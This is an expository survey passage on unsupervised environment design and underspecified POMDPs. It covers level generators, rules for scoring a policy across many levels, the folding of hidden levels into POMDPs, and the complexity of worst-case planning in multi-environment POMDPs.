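*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the weakness of designers that build the whole maze in advance to two problems. The designer makes many choices before it gets any reward, and the agents it is learning about keep changing. It often settles on a narrow range of levels. A bonus for varied choices, along with other changes, made PAIRED perform as well as the best replay and editing methods in several tests. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* reports the same narrowing when a designer always starts from an empty Lode Runner level, and counters it by filling in about ten random squares before the designer starts during training.

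Mead and colleagues' DEGen builds the maze while the agent explores it. The designer fills in only the squares that come into view, so it gets feedback sooner and does no unnecessary work. This departs from the usual idea of a level, because whether a wall exists may depend on which way the agent turned. The parameter setting would have to be a rule for placing walls rather than a fixed layout, as with the gust that depends on how a robot leans.

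DEGen's advantage was clearest in large mazes where the agent might need a key to open a door. A random generator can easily include a key and a door, but it seldom blocks every route around the door. PAIRED also has trouble here, because an antagonist that has never needed the key can't show the designer that such mazes are solvable. On 13-by-13 training grids, DEGen's agents solved 93% of the test mazes, against 90% for editing and 84% for replay with the same score. On 17-by-17 grids, DEGen and replay were nearly level, at 78% and 77%. On 21-by-21 grids, DEGen reached 80%, against 31% for editing and 43% for replay. DEGen took about four times as long to train, though, which seems hard to justify for small grids.

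The high figures for PACE may also overstate how well it works, because Yuan and colleagues chose its settings using the same 12 mazes on which they report its results. They tuned the competing methods on these mazes as well. Their other test was Craftax, a survival game with many kinds of tasks. PACE had the highest average reward, at 31.2, but uniform sampling came second with 27.7, ahead of both replay methods and the editing method. An elaborate generator can do worse than uniform sampling when its score favors the wrong levels.

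Some of the gains may come from easy levels early in training, not from adapting levels to the agent. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compared generators for training simulated four-legged robots. A curriculum of gradually harder terrain was in the leading group of methods in 13 of 20 comparisons, while uniformly random levels never were. On the easier random test levels, some method that included easy training levels was in the leading group for every robot, whether or not it selected levels to suit the agent. The order of levels can also matter. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), a planned sequence of environments led to success in every run, while random sequences succeeded 10% of the time with a short training budget. Sorting the random sequences by complexity raised that only to 13%, so putting easy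 levels first was not enough by itself.

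## How is one policy judged across many levels?

An underspecified POMDP gives a policy one value for each level and no overall score. One policy is clearly better than another if it does at least as well in every level and better in some. More often, each policy does better in some levels, as when one mouse is quicker in open rooms and another in narrow corridors. The model includes no weights for the two kinds of maze, so to rank the mice we need a rule that turns each one's list of values into a single number.

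### Means, worst cases and regrets

The most common rule is the *mean* value under a level distribution Λ:

V(π; Λ) = E[V(π; θ)], where θ comes from Λ

Domain randomization trains an agent to make this mean high. The mean depends heavily on Λ. A corner-seeking mouse has a high mean if the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 mazes, and a low one if the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere.

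The *worst case*, min V(π; θ) over all θ, needs no distribution. Neither does *worst-case regret*. The regret of a policy in one level is its shortfall from the best value that any policy attains there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′

Worst-case regret is the largest of these shortfalls, so lower is better. It may be above zero even for the best single policy, because an agent may not be able to tell two levels apart in time to act optimally in both. Under a fixed Λ, mean regret ranks policies in the same order as mean value, because the best attainable values don't depend on which policy we are judging. Regret and value can rank policies differently when we compare worst cases instead of means.

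The *tail mean*, which many papers call conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average value over the worst fraction α of levels, weighted by Λ. With α = 100% it is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks, it approaches the worst case among the levels that Λ can produce.

Three of these rules are much older than reinforcement learning. Dennis and colleagues connect them to work on decisions under ignorance, where the decision-maker doesn't know the probabilities. Uniform domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats the unknown cases as equally likely. Minimax training corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin principle, and PAIRED corresponds to Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule.

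### One steady policy and five uneven ones

Dennis and colleagues use a small table of payoffs for six deterministic policies on five levels to show how these rules can give different results. A score of 75 or more counts as success and a score of 0 as failure. The last three columns show the results of three of the rules.

| Policy | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | θ₅ | Uniform mean | Worst case | Worst-case regret |
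|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| πA | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| πB | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| πC | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| πD | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| πE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| πF | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

All five uneven policies have a higher uniform mean than πA, the only policy that succeeds in every level. πA ranks first by worst-case score and by worst-case regret. The best score in each level is 100, so πA has a regret of 25 everywhere, while πB has a regret of 100 in θ₁.

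Which policy has the higher tail mean depends on α. Over the worst fifth of the levels, πA averages 75 and πB averages 0. πB's average rises to 50 over the worst two fifths, about 67 over the worst three fifths, and 75 over the worst four fifths, where it equals πA's. πB has the higher tail mean only when α is above 80%.

No fixed distribution Λ over the levels makes πA the best policy. If Λ gives θ₁ a probability of λ₁, the mean value of πB is 100(1 − λ₁), and the other four uneven policies follow the same pattern. The five probabilities add up to 1, so the five means add up to 400 and average 80 for every Λ. At least one of them therefore beats πA's 75.

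This argument relies on the policies being deterministic. Suppose an agent picks one of the five uneven policies at random when an episode starts and follows it to the end. Its value is 80 in every level, so it beats πA on the mean, the worst case and worst-case regret (which falls to 20). But it fails in one episode out of five in every level. A designer who can't tolerate that would still want πA, but can't express this preference with any of the rules above, because V(π; θ) is an average over the episodes within a level.

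### When the worst case picks a policy that never succeeds

A second table from the same paper has two levels, and no policy can succeed in θ₂.

| Policy | θ₁ | θ₂ | Uniform mean | Worst case | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| πG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| πH | 100 | −1 | 49.5 | −1 | 1 |

The worst-case rule selects πG even though it never succeeds, because πG loses one point less in a level where no policy can succeed. The rule is also useless in the cheese maze, where every policy has a worst case of exactly 0 because no reward is negative and Θ includes mazes where walls cut off the cheese.

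Hopeless levels do much less damage to worst-case regret, because the best attainable value is low there too. Dennis and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, any policy that minimizes worst-case regret succeeds in every level where success is possible. The conditions are that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the range of scores within either group, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is smaller than the gap in every level, because its score and the best score always fall in the same group. A policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap there, so it can't minimize worst-case regret.

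The condition on the gap is hard to meet. In the navigation tasks of the same paper, a success scores between 0.1 and 1 and a failure scores 0. The successes span a range of 0.9, but the gap between the lowest success and a failure is only 0.1, so the theorem doesn't cover those tasks. An agent that fails a long maze where the best possible score is 0.2 has a regret of only 0.2, and taking a slow route through a short maze can produce more. If an agent can do better on one maze only by doing worse on the other, minimizing worst-case regret may mean failing the long one. An agent that sees the whole level doesn't face this trade-off, because a single policy can then be optimal on every level.

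A policy's regret also depends on what other policies can do. Suppose one policy scores 60 in each of two levels, and another scores 100 in the first and 30 in the second. If these are the only policies, their worst-case regrets are 40 and 30, so the second is better. Now add a third policy that scores 0 in the first level and 100 in the second. The best attainable score in the second level rises to 100, the first two policies' worst-case regrets become 40 and 70, and the first policy is now better than the second. Within one UPOMDP the set of possible policies is fixed, so this reversal can't happen. But researchers who estimate the best attainable value from the agents they have, as PAIRED does with its antagonist, can rank policies differently if they use different agents.

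Researchers can compute the true best value only in simple environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do so for their mazes with a graph algorithm, but in more complex environments researchers rely on approximations. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two common approximations in a robot navigation simulator and found that they correlated with the agent's success rate rather than its regret. Methods that used these scores to choose which levels to store ended up with levels that the agent already solved 84% to 97% of the time on average. Worst-case regret is therefore used more often as a training objective than as a reported score.

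### Rankings that an environment policy can express

Another way to score an agent policy π is to take its mean value, V(π; Λ(π)), under the level distribution that an environment policy Λ assigns to it. Dennis and colleagues found that nearly every ranking of policies can arise in this way.

One policy *totally dominates* another if its lowest value in any level is above the other's highest value in any level. A theorem for deterministic policies in a finite UPOMDP states that some environment policy reproduces a given ranking if and only if the ranking places every totally dominated policy below the policies that dominate it and ties any policies that earn the same constant value across all levels.

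The proof uses the freedom to choose Λ(π) separately for each policy. Putting all the probability on a policy's worst level gives its minimum value, putting it all on the best level gives its maximum, and mixtures give everything in between. Each policy therefore has an interval of possible scores. To reproduce a ranking, start with the lowest policy and work upward, choosing from each interval a number above the ones already chosen but low enough to leave room for the policies still to come. Total domination is the case in which one interval lies entirely below another, so no choice of distributions can reverse the order. (The stated conditions miss a borderline case. If one policy scores 0 and 1 in two levels and another scores 1 and 2, neither totally dominates the other, yet no distributions can put the first strictly ahead.)

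In the five-level table, πA scores 75 under any distribution. πB scores 50 if half the probability is on θ₁ and the rest is divided evenly among the other levels. The other four policies also score 50 if each has half the probability on its own bad level. πA then ranks first, which no fixed distribution could achieve. Dennis and colleagues also construct an environment policy for minimax regret. It starts with a baseline distribution for each policy, chosen so that all policies except dominated ones have the same mean. It then adjusts the probability on the level where each policy's regret is highest, so that policies with a larger worst-case regret get lower scores.

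The theorem covers terrible rankings as well as sensible ones. Consider a mouse that always finds the cheese when a path exists and a mouse that always goes to the corner. An environment policy can assign the first a maze with no path to the cheese and the second a maze with the cheese in the corner, so the corner-seeker ranks higher. The theorem therefore establishes that environment policies can express a very wide range of decision rules, but not which rule to use.

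It also doesn't reduce these rules to ordinary training in one environment, because the distribution changes whenever the policy does. Suppose an agent in the five-level example follows πB and trains on the distribution we assigned to πB. On those levels πB averages 50, πA averages 75 and πC averages 87.5, so the agent switches to πC. The distribution then shifts toward θ₂, where πC fails, and πB scores higher than πA again. An agent that always switches to the best policy for the current levels never settles on πA, even though πA has the highest V(π; Λ(π)).

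A similar worry applies to real training, which changes a policy gradually. Monette and colleagues treat worst-case regret as a game in which an adversary picks the level distribution with the highest mean regret and the agent tries to minimize that regret. The adversary gains nothing from mixing levels, since an average can't exceed its largest term. They point out that PAIRED's guarantees apply only if the game reaches an equilibrium, which nothing ensures. Their own method rewards the adversary for spreading probability over many levels, and they prove that it finds a policy where the slope of the objective is close to zero. This guarantee is local, so a much better policy may exist elsewhere. The version they used in experiments also relaxes some of the proof's assumptions.

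### What a sample of levels can miss

The cheese maze has far too many levels for anyone to list a policy's values in full, so researchers test on a sample.

Suppose a mouse always reaches the cheese in 999 of every 1,000 mazes and always fails in the other one. A random test can miss the bad mazes, just as a short list of training seeds can. A test of 256 mazes has about a 77% chance of missing them all. If the mouse gets a perfect score on that test, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that bad mazes make up less than about 1.2% of the distribution. The test would need about 3,000 mazes to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad maze.

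A larger sample still won't help much if we look only at the mean. Among 10,000 mazes we would expect ten bad ones, and the mean success rate would be 99.9%. The success rate would be 90% on the worst 1% of mazes and 0 on the worst 0.1%. Rutherford and colleagues use this kind of tail mean to evaluate policies. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels, run the policy ten times on each and find the α% with the lowest success rates. Then they run the policy again on those levels and report the new average. They leave out unsolvable levels because these would fill the tail with zeros for every policy.

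The second run matters because ranking and scoring levels on the same episodes makes the worst quarter look worse than it is. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, the benchmark for four-legged robots, includes a simulation of 2,000 levels in which the policy has exactly a 50% chance of success in each episode. With four episodes per level, we would expect about 6% of the levels to show no successes and another 25% to show only one, purely by luck. The worst quarter consists entirely of these unlucky levels, and its average success rate is 0.19 instead of 0.5. Ranking the levels on one set of episodes and scoring them on another gives 0.49. When levels differ in difficulty, a smaller error in the other direction remains, because a noisy ranking puts some easier levels in the worst quarter and the result can look slightly too good.

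Researchers usually train several agents with the same method, and these agents can have different weaknesses. If πB through πF came from five runs of one method, averaging over the runs would give 80 in every level, which would hide that each agent scores 0 in at least one. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this by computing the tail separately for each trained agent and then averaging the results. They also compare methods level by level, using success rates averaged over runs. This comparison can show whether one method is better in nearly every level, but it can hide the faults of individual agents.

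### Which levels to test on

Many papers test agents on a few hand-drawn levels, such as Labyrinth. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of levels is arbitrary and doesn't test whether an agent copes with its own worst solvable levels. Their results support the objection. Most of the methods they compared did about equally well on a standard set of hand-drawn mazes, but in the tail of the random mazes, their own method, which trains on levels that the agent solves about half the time, was clearly better. This advantage depended on the distribution of mazes. When they tested on mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, the methods performed very similarly even in the tail.

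Hand-drawn levels can still be useful because they can include long walls, which random placement seldom produces. Liu and Chen used both kinds of level to test PATH, a method that trains along sequences of gradually harder levels. On 1,000 random mazes, PATH solved 99.4%, and the replay and editing methods each solved about 98%. The gap was much larger on ten difficult hand-drawn mazes, where PATH solved 98% and the other two solved around 80%.

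Liu and Chen also report the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging. By this measure, the editing method was nearly perfect on the hand-drawn mazes too. Dropping extreme scores makes a comparison less sensitive to a few unusual results, but here it removed many of the failures. The interquartile mean therefore tends to hide the weak spots that a tail mean exposes.

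Results from a few hand-drawn levels can also be very uncertain. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) reports a solve rate of 20% for one method on one maze problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 80%. Tests can become too easy as well. Monette and colleagues adopted the tail measure of Rutherford and colleagues but dropped the single-robot navigation task because methods already scored close to the maximum on it. In their maze experiments, a version of their method that used exact regret clearly outperformed the others on the tail measure.

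The robot benchmark, one of the broadest comparisons so far, tests each agent on 2,048 random terrains at each of several difficulties, and on seven kinds of structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no agent trained on. On three of the five robots, the best method on the easier random terrains was not the best on the structured ones. On one of these three, one method solved 59.0% of the random terrains and 30.1% of the structured ones, while another solved 60.1% and 42.8%. Taking the mean over only the worst quarter of the random terrains, instead of all of them, changed the leading methods much less. On four robots, the leading group by this mean was all or part of the leading group by the overall mean.

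This differs from what Rutherford and colleagues found, perhaps because the easier random terrains weren't different enough from one another. On one robot, agents trained on uniformly random terrain succeeded 84.5% of the time overall and 84.6% on the supposedly hardest quarter. A tail mean isn't very informative when all the levels are about equally hard, and it measures performance only on the distribution the levels were drawn from.

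Researchers who suspect a particular fault can choose levels that would expose it. To test whether their mice pursue the cheese or the corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use 256 mazes from a generator that places the cheese away from the corner. Some of these mazes have no solution, so they use agents trained only with the cheese away from the corner as a guide to the highest score to expect. In another test, they keep the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and move the cheese through 122 positions to map where the agent succeeds. Both tests require researchers to know in advance that the cheese's position is the setting to vary.

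## Can an underspecified POMDP be reduced to an ordinary POMDP?

An underspecified POMDP with a fixed level distribution Λ can be reduced to an ordinary POMDP by treating θ as a hidden part of the state, which we call *folding*. This reduction is useful because there are decades of algorithms and theorems for ordinary POMDPs. Without a fixed distribution, folding gives a POMDP whose starting belief is unspecified, and solving it can require a kind of policy that is never needed for an ordinary POMDP.

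### Folding the level into the state

Suppose θ stays the same throughout an episode. Write P₀(s | θ) for the probability that level θ starts in state s, and T(s′ | s, a, θ) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The folded POMDP keeps the original actions, observations and discount factor. The other parts are as follows.

| Part | In the folded POMDP |
|---|---|
| States | all pairs (s, θ) |
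| Start | (s, θ) with probability Λ(θ) P₀(s \| θ) |
| Transitions | from (s, θ) to (s′, θ) with probability T(s′ \| s, a, θ), and never to a pair with a different θ |
| Observation in (s, θ) | I(s), as before |
| Reward in (s, θ) | R(s), as before |

If the level also affects observations and rewards, as in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), the last two rows become I(s, θ) and R(s, θ). Either way, the agent can learn only as much about θ as before. If the original policy could see the whole level, the folded observation is the pair (s, θ), and the result is an ordinary MDP.

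To prove that folding preserves values, note first that a policy chooses actions from the history of observations and actions. Folding changes neither, so both models have the same policies. Now fix a policy π and consider one possible course of an episode, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. In level θ, it has probability

P₀(s₀ | θ) · π(a₀ | h₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀, θ) · π(a₁ | h₁) · …

where hₜ is everything the agent has observed and done before it chooses aₜ. In the folded POMDP, the same course of events with the same hidden θ has this probability times Λ(θ), because the episode draws θ once and keeps it. The policy's factors are the same in both models since hₜ is the same. The rewards are the same too. If we weight each course's discounted reward by its probability and add up all the courses in level θ, we get Λ(θ) V(π; θ). Adding up the levels gives

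V_folded(π) = Σ Λ(θ) V(π; θ) = V(π; Λ)

A policy's value in the folded POMDP is therefore its mean value over levels, and the best policy in one sense is the best in the other. (For an infinite Θ, an integral replaces the sum.)

*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) calls this construction a hidden mixture. Domain randomization already trains an agent in a hidden mixture, without requiring anyone to write out the enlarged state space.

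### What the agent learns about its level

Since θ is part of the hidden state, the usual belief update applies to it. After action a and observation o, the new belief in each pair with I(s′) = o is

b′(s′, θ) = (1/N) Σ b(s, θ) T(s′ | s, a, θ)

where the sum runs over s, and N makes all the beliefs add up to 1. Pairs that don't fit the observation get a belief of 0. Adding up the pairs that share a level gives the belief in that level:

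b′(θ) = b(θ) · Pr(o | θ, h, a) / N

Here Pr(o | θ, h, a) is the probability of observing o in level θ, given the history h and action a. A level becomes more probable when the observation is more likely in that level than it is, on average, in the others.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese either two steps to the left (probability 0.9) or two steps to the right. It can't detect the cheese until it arrives. Every step, including the first, multiplies the reward by 0.9. (The formula for value given earlier leaves the first step undiscounted. Using it here would divide all the values below by 0.9 and change no comparison.) If the mouse starts in the right direction, it reaches the cheese in two steps and scores 0.9² = 0.81. If it starts in the wrong direction, it needs two steps out and four back, and scores 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531. The two sensible plans have these values:

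Left first: 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.531 ≈ 0.782

Right first: 0.9 × 0.531 + 0.1 × 0.81 ≈ 0.559

No other plan beats going left first, because any plan needs at least two steps to reach one end and at least four more to reach the other.

The mouse learns nothing from its first step to the left, since neither level has cheese there, so its belief in "left" stays at 0.9. The second step either ends the episode or lowers that belief to 0.

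The mouse learns more gradually if moves can fail. Suppose each move has a 0.2 chance of leaving the mouse where it was, and the mouse can't tell. If the cheese is on the left, the chance that the mouse hasn't reached it is 0.36 after two attempts, 0.104 after three and 0.027 after four. So if the mouse still hasn't found the cheese, its belief in "left" falls from 0.9 to about 0.76, 0.48 and 0.20. The mouse is now unsure about its position as well as its level, and the two are connected, because if the cheese is on the left, the mouse can't yet have taken two successful steps.

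Once the agent's belief in a level reaches 0, it stays there, because each update multiplies the old belief. A belief about position can recover, since a mouse can rule out a square now and walk onto it later. So when the agent sees the state and only the level is hidden, the entropy of its belief, a measure of uncertainty, never increases on average. It can increase in a particular episode, as it did when three fruitless moves took the mouse from fairly sure to undecided. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) proves a partial converse to folding, that any POMDP whose belief entropy never increases can be turned into a family of fully observed levels with a prior distribution.

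### Parameters that change at every step

Dennis and colleagues also allow θ to change during an episode. Whether the reduction to an ordinary POMDP then needs a larger state depends on how the successive values of θ are related.

Consider a door that the mouse can't see and that has a 20% chance of being closed at the mouse's first push. If every step draws the door's position afresh, the closed door is just a 20% chance that a push fails. We can average the setting into the transition function,

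T̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ λ(θ) T(s′ | s, a, θ)

where λ(θ) is the probability of θ at each step. The state doesn't have to grow. This works because the draws are independent and each affects only its own transition, so a failed push tells the mouse nothing about the next one. A second push still succeeds 80% of the time.

Now suppose that one draw decides the door's position for the whole episode. The first push fails as often as before, but after a failure the second push is certain to fail too, so the mouse should look for another route. A door that tends to stay as it is falls between these two cases. If a closed door has a 90% chance of still being closed one step later, a second push after a failure succeeds 10% of the time. Averaging would recommend the same behavior for all three doors.

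For the reduction to work, the hidden state must include whatever helps predict later parameter settings. For a door that has two settings and tends to stay as it is, the current setting is enough, and including it only doubles the number of states. An arbitrary distribution over sequences of settings can require including the entire sequence, which multiplies the number of states by up to the number of possible sequences.

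### When nobody can supply the probabilities

Sometimes no choice of Λ is defensible. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experts who disagree about protecting an endangered bird from feral cats. One expert says that a low bird population has a 60% chance of staying low after an attempt to control the cats, and another says 20%. A third agrees with the first about the cats but thinks observers are more likely to mistake a medium population for a high one. Each expert's opinion defines a POMDP, and the conservationists need one policy that does acceptably well whichever expert is right.

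A *multi-environment POMDP* is a finite set of POMDPs that have the same states, actions and observations but can differ in their starting distributions, transitions, observation functions and rewards. The environments have no probabilities attached, and the usual aim is to maximize a policy's worst value in any of them. Bovy and colleagues (2025) describe underspecified POMDPs as equivalent to this model, which is right as long as Θ is finite and θ stays fixed within an episode. However, researchers who use underspecified POMDPs for environment design often care about regret rather than worst-case value. A *hidden-model POMDP* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*) is nearly the same as a multi-environment POMDP, except that all the environments share an observation function.

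Bovy and colleagues (2025) prove that any multi-environment POMDP can become a single POMDP with a *set* of starting beliefs, which they call an adversarial-belief POMDP. The construction resembles folding:

1. Each state becomes a pair (s, i), where i is the environment and never changes.
2. Each environment also gets a blank starting state, where the agent has only one possible action, receives no reward and sees a dummy observation.
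3. The first transition draws an ordinary state from environment i's own starting distribution.
4. Rewards after that are divided by γ, to make up for the extra step.
5. The allowed starting beliefs are all the probability distributions over the blank states.

Every starting belief corresponds to a level distribution Λ, so this is the folded POMDP with Λ left unspecified. By the same calculation as before, a policy's value under a starting belief is a weighted average of its values in the environments. The lowest weighted average puts all its weight on the worst environment, so the worst starting belief gives each policy exactly its worst-case value over environments. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to worst-case planning, likewise describes the worst case as the infimum over all weighted averages.

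The conversion also works in reverse. A POMDP whose possible starting beliefs are all the distributions over some set of states can become a family of environments that differ only in their transitions. So we can rewrite any multi-environment POMDP so that only the transitions vary, with a modest increase in size. We can also rewrite it so that only observations and rewards vary, but then each state has to record the current state of every environment at once. For 10 states and 5 environments, this second version has 10⁵ states, compared with roughly 50 for the first.

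### A game in which the opponent moves once

The open starting belief can also be seen as a move in a game. The opponent, conventionally called nature, picks the environment in the first round, and its later actions have no effect. The agent tries to maximize the total reward, and nature tries to minimize it. Researchers call the game *one-sided* because nature sees everything while the agent sees only its observations. The agent has to make a dummy move in the first round because it could otherwise use that move as an extra source of randomness.

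In the corridor without probabilities, a mouse that always goes left first can be sure of only 0.531, because the cheese may be on the right. The same holds for always going right first. A mouse that tosses a fair coin and then follows the chosen plan scores

½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.531 ≈ 0.671

wherever the cheese is. No policy can guarantee more. If nature also places the cheese by a fair coin toss, both plans average 0.671 and every other plan does no better.

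This agreement is an instance of the minimax theorem. With finitely many environments and a limited number of steps,

max over π of min over θ of V(π; θ) = min over Λ of max over π of V(π; Λ)

The right-hand side is an optimization over ordinary folded POMDPs. Folding in the worst Λ and solving the resulting POMDP gives the correct value, but the policy found this way may not guarantee that value. In the corridor, the worst Λ is 50–50. "Always left first" is optimal for the POMDP folded with that Λ, with a value of 0.671, but it guarantees only 0.531.

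The corridor also shows why no construction could turn the worst-case problem into an ordinary POMDP with the same policies and values. In an ordinary POMDP, tossing a coin to choose between two policies gives the average of their values, which can't exceed the larger one. Here both pure plans have a worst-case value of 0.531, but tossing a coin to choose between them has a worst-case value of 0.671.

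Bovy and colleagues (2025) use linear programming to find the right mixture of policies. Each deterministic policy has one value for each starting state that nature can pick. One linear program finds the starting belief that minimizes the best policy's value, a second finds the mixture with the highest guaranteed value, and these two values are equal. The agent can draw one policy at the start and follow it to the end, or get the same behavior by randomizing as it goes along. The mouse, for example, can toss a coin before its first step and remember the result.

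*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that with n environments a mixture of at most n deterministic policies is enough. In one of its examples, the agent has four actions and doesn't know which of two states it starts in. Action a is best in one state and b in the other, and an even mixture of a and b guarantees 0.5. An even mixture of c and d guarantees 0.75, although neither action is best in either state. Mixing the best policies for each level can therefore miss the best guarantee.

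### Questions for which any prior will do

*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives an earlier construction that produces an ordinary POMDP without a worst-case prior. It covers environments in which the agent always sees the state but doesn't know which environment it is in. In one example, the agent can ask two questions before guessing which of three environments it is in. The answer to the first question separates environment 1 from the other two, and the agent needs the second question to tell those two apart.

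A set of environments can be combined into one POMDP, their *disjoint union*, which has a separate copy of the states for each environment. The hidden state is the pair (s, i), where i is the environment and s is the state within it. The agent observes only s, and every environment is equally likely at the start. A single policy can reach a target with probability 1 in every environment if and only if some policy reaches it with probability 1 in the union.

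The uniform prior does not change the answer here because an average of probabilities equals 1 only if every probability with positive weight equals 1. Any other prior that gives every environment positive weight would lead to the same answer. Bordais and Raskin show that the agreement extends to parity objectives, a broad class of conditions on what happens in the long run. A designer can therefore use any prior that includes every maze to check whether one policy can always find the cheese in all of them, but the choice of prior matters when asking how soon the policy can find it, as the corridor example shows.

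### If nature can keep changing the level

Methods for robust POMDPs, which plan for the worst case over a set of possible transition or observation probabilities, often let those probabilities change at every step. Galesloot and colleagues point out that this can be overly conservative when the real environment is unknown but fixed.

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) describes the difference as *stickiness*. Nature's choices are fixed from the start under full stickiness and never become fixed under zero stickiness. Under partial stickiness, nature can wait but must eventually commit. We can apply all three to the corridor, assuming that nature sees where the mouse is.

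| When nature must fix the cheese's position | Highest value the mouse can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.671 |
| When the mouse first reaches an end | 0.531 |
| Never | 0 |

In the second case, nature puts the cheese at the opposite end after the mouse picks one, so tossing a coin no longer helps. In the third, nature moves the cheese away whenever the mouse gets close. Neither case describes a mouse in a real but unfamiliar maze.

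One practical advantage of the conservative models is that they can be rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that standard methods then apply directly to fully observed problems, even when the set of possible transition functions is finite.

Galesloot and colleagues illustrate what an agent can gain from a fixed environment. Their agent crosses a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It sees only whether there is an obstacle in its current row, and wind sometimes blows it south. The best policy they found for each obstacle position hit the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle was in at least one of the other positions. With a policy that had two memory states, the agent used its observations to infer where the obstacle was. That policy's worst-case score was equivalent to at most a 2% chance of a single collision.

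### How much harder planning becomes

Folding the level into the state multiplies the number of states by the number of levels. One 13-by-13 cheese maze has about 22,000 combinations of mouse position and steps left. With all 5.3 × 10⁵⁴ levels, the folded version has more than 10⁵⁹ states, and an exact belief would need a probability for each. An exact planner has to account for all these probabilities, but a learning agent can avoid them by training on sampled levels.

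Complexity theory measures how the difficulty of a problem grows with the size of its description. An algorithm can solve a problem in the class P in time polynomial in its size. For a problem in NP, an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take far longer to solve. The class ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE, concerns whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

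Brice and colleagues prove that finding the best worst-case value over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete for multi-environment POMDPs, as it is for a single POMDP. But Bovy and colleagues (2026) show that adding environments can make special cases harder.

| Problem, with a limited number of steps | One environment | Several environments, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the state | in P | PSPACE-complete |
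| Agent sees the state only at random moments | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Agent sees nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Transitions and observations are deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| General POMDP | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| General POMDP, but the policy uses only the time and the latest observation | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

Folding several deterministic POMDPs together gives another deterministic POMDP, so the shortcuts for that class still work. The same is true for POMDPs in which the agent sees nothing. But folding several fully observed environments gives a problem that is only partially observed, because the agent doesn't see which environment it is in.

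The last row of the table has a different cause. The best worst-case policy may need to randomize, and a policy without memory can't coordinate its random choices from one step to the next. In the corridor, a mouse without memory that tosses a coin to choose its first step wouldn't know which way to go on its second.

The cheese maze with a limited view is deterministic, which puts it in one of the easier rows. But complexity results of this kind assume that the input lists every environment, and a list of 10⁵⁴ levels would be impossible to write. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve the exact value problem in all cases, even for a single POMDP.

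Hidden levels can also be computationally easier to handle than hidden states in general. van der Vegt and colleagues prove that their question about reaching a target with certainty is PSPACE-complete for fully observed environments. For POMDPs in general, it is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE. Their algorithm relies on the fact that an environment, once ruled out, stays ruled out. A successful policy may still need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments.

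In experiments, the time needed to find a worst-case policy rises quickly with the number of environments. Bovy and colleagues (2025) tested a problem in which a robot on a 3-by-3 grid doesn't know which rocks are good. Finding a worst-case policy took 2.1 times as long as solving all the environments separately when there were two, 17.7 times as long with three and 65.1 times with four. Brice and colleagues developed a faster method that solved a version with 35 environments and 574 states in about 13 minutes, while the earlier method ran out of time after an hour. But that version lasted only five steps, and the longest problem they solved lasted seven.

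The method of Galesloot and colleagues handles more than 100,000 environments. It limits the policy's memory, then repeatedly finds the environment where the current policy does worst and adjusts the policy to do better there. It can evaluate so many environments because it uses what they have in common instead of checking them one at a time. The tradeoff is that it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

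### What disappears from view

Even when folding is exact, it discards a distinction that matters to the designer, because the folded POMDP doesn't mark any part of the state as the level. In the earlier T-maze, where a coin toss decides which arm holds the goal, an agent's regret depends on whether the toss happens within a single level or chooses between two. Both versions fold into essentially the same POMDP, so we can't work out the regret from the folded POMDP alone.

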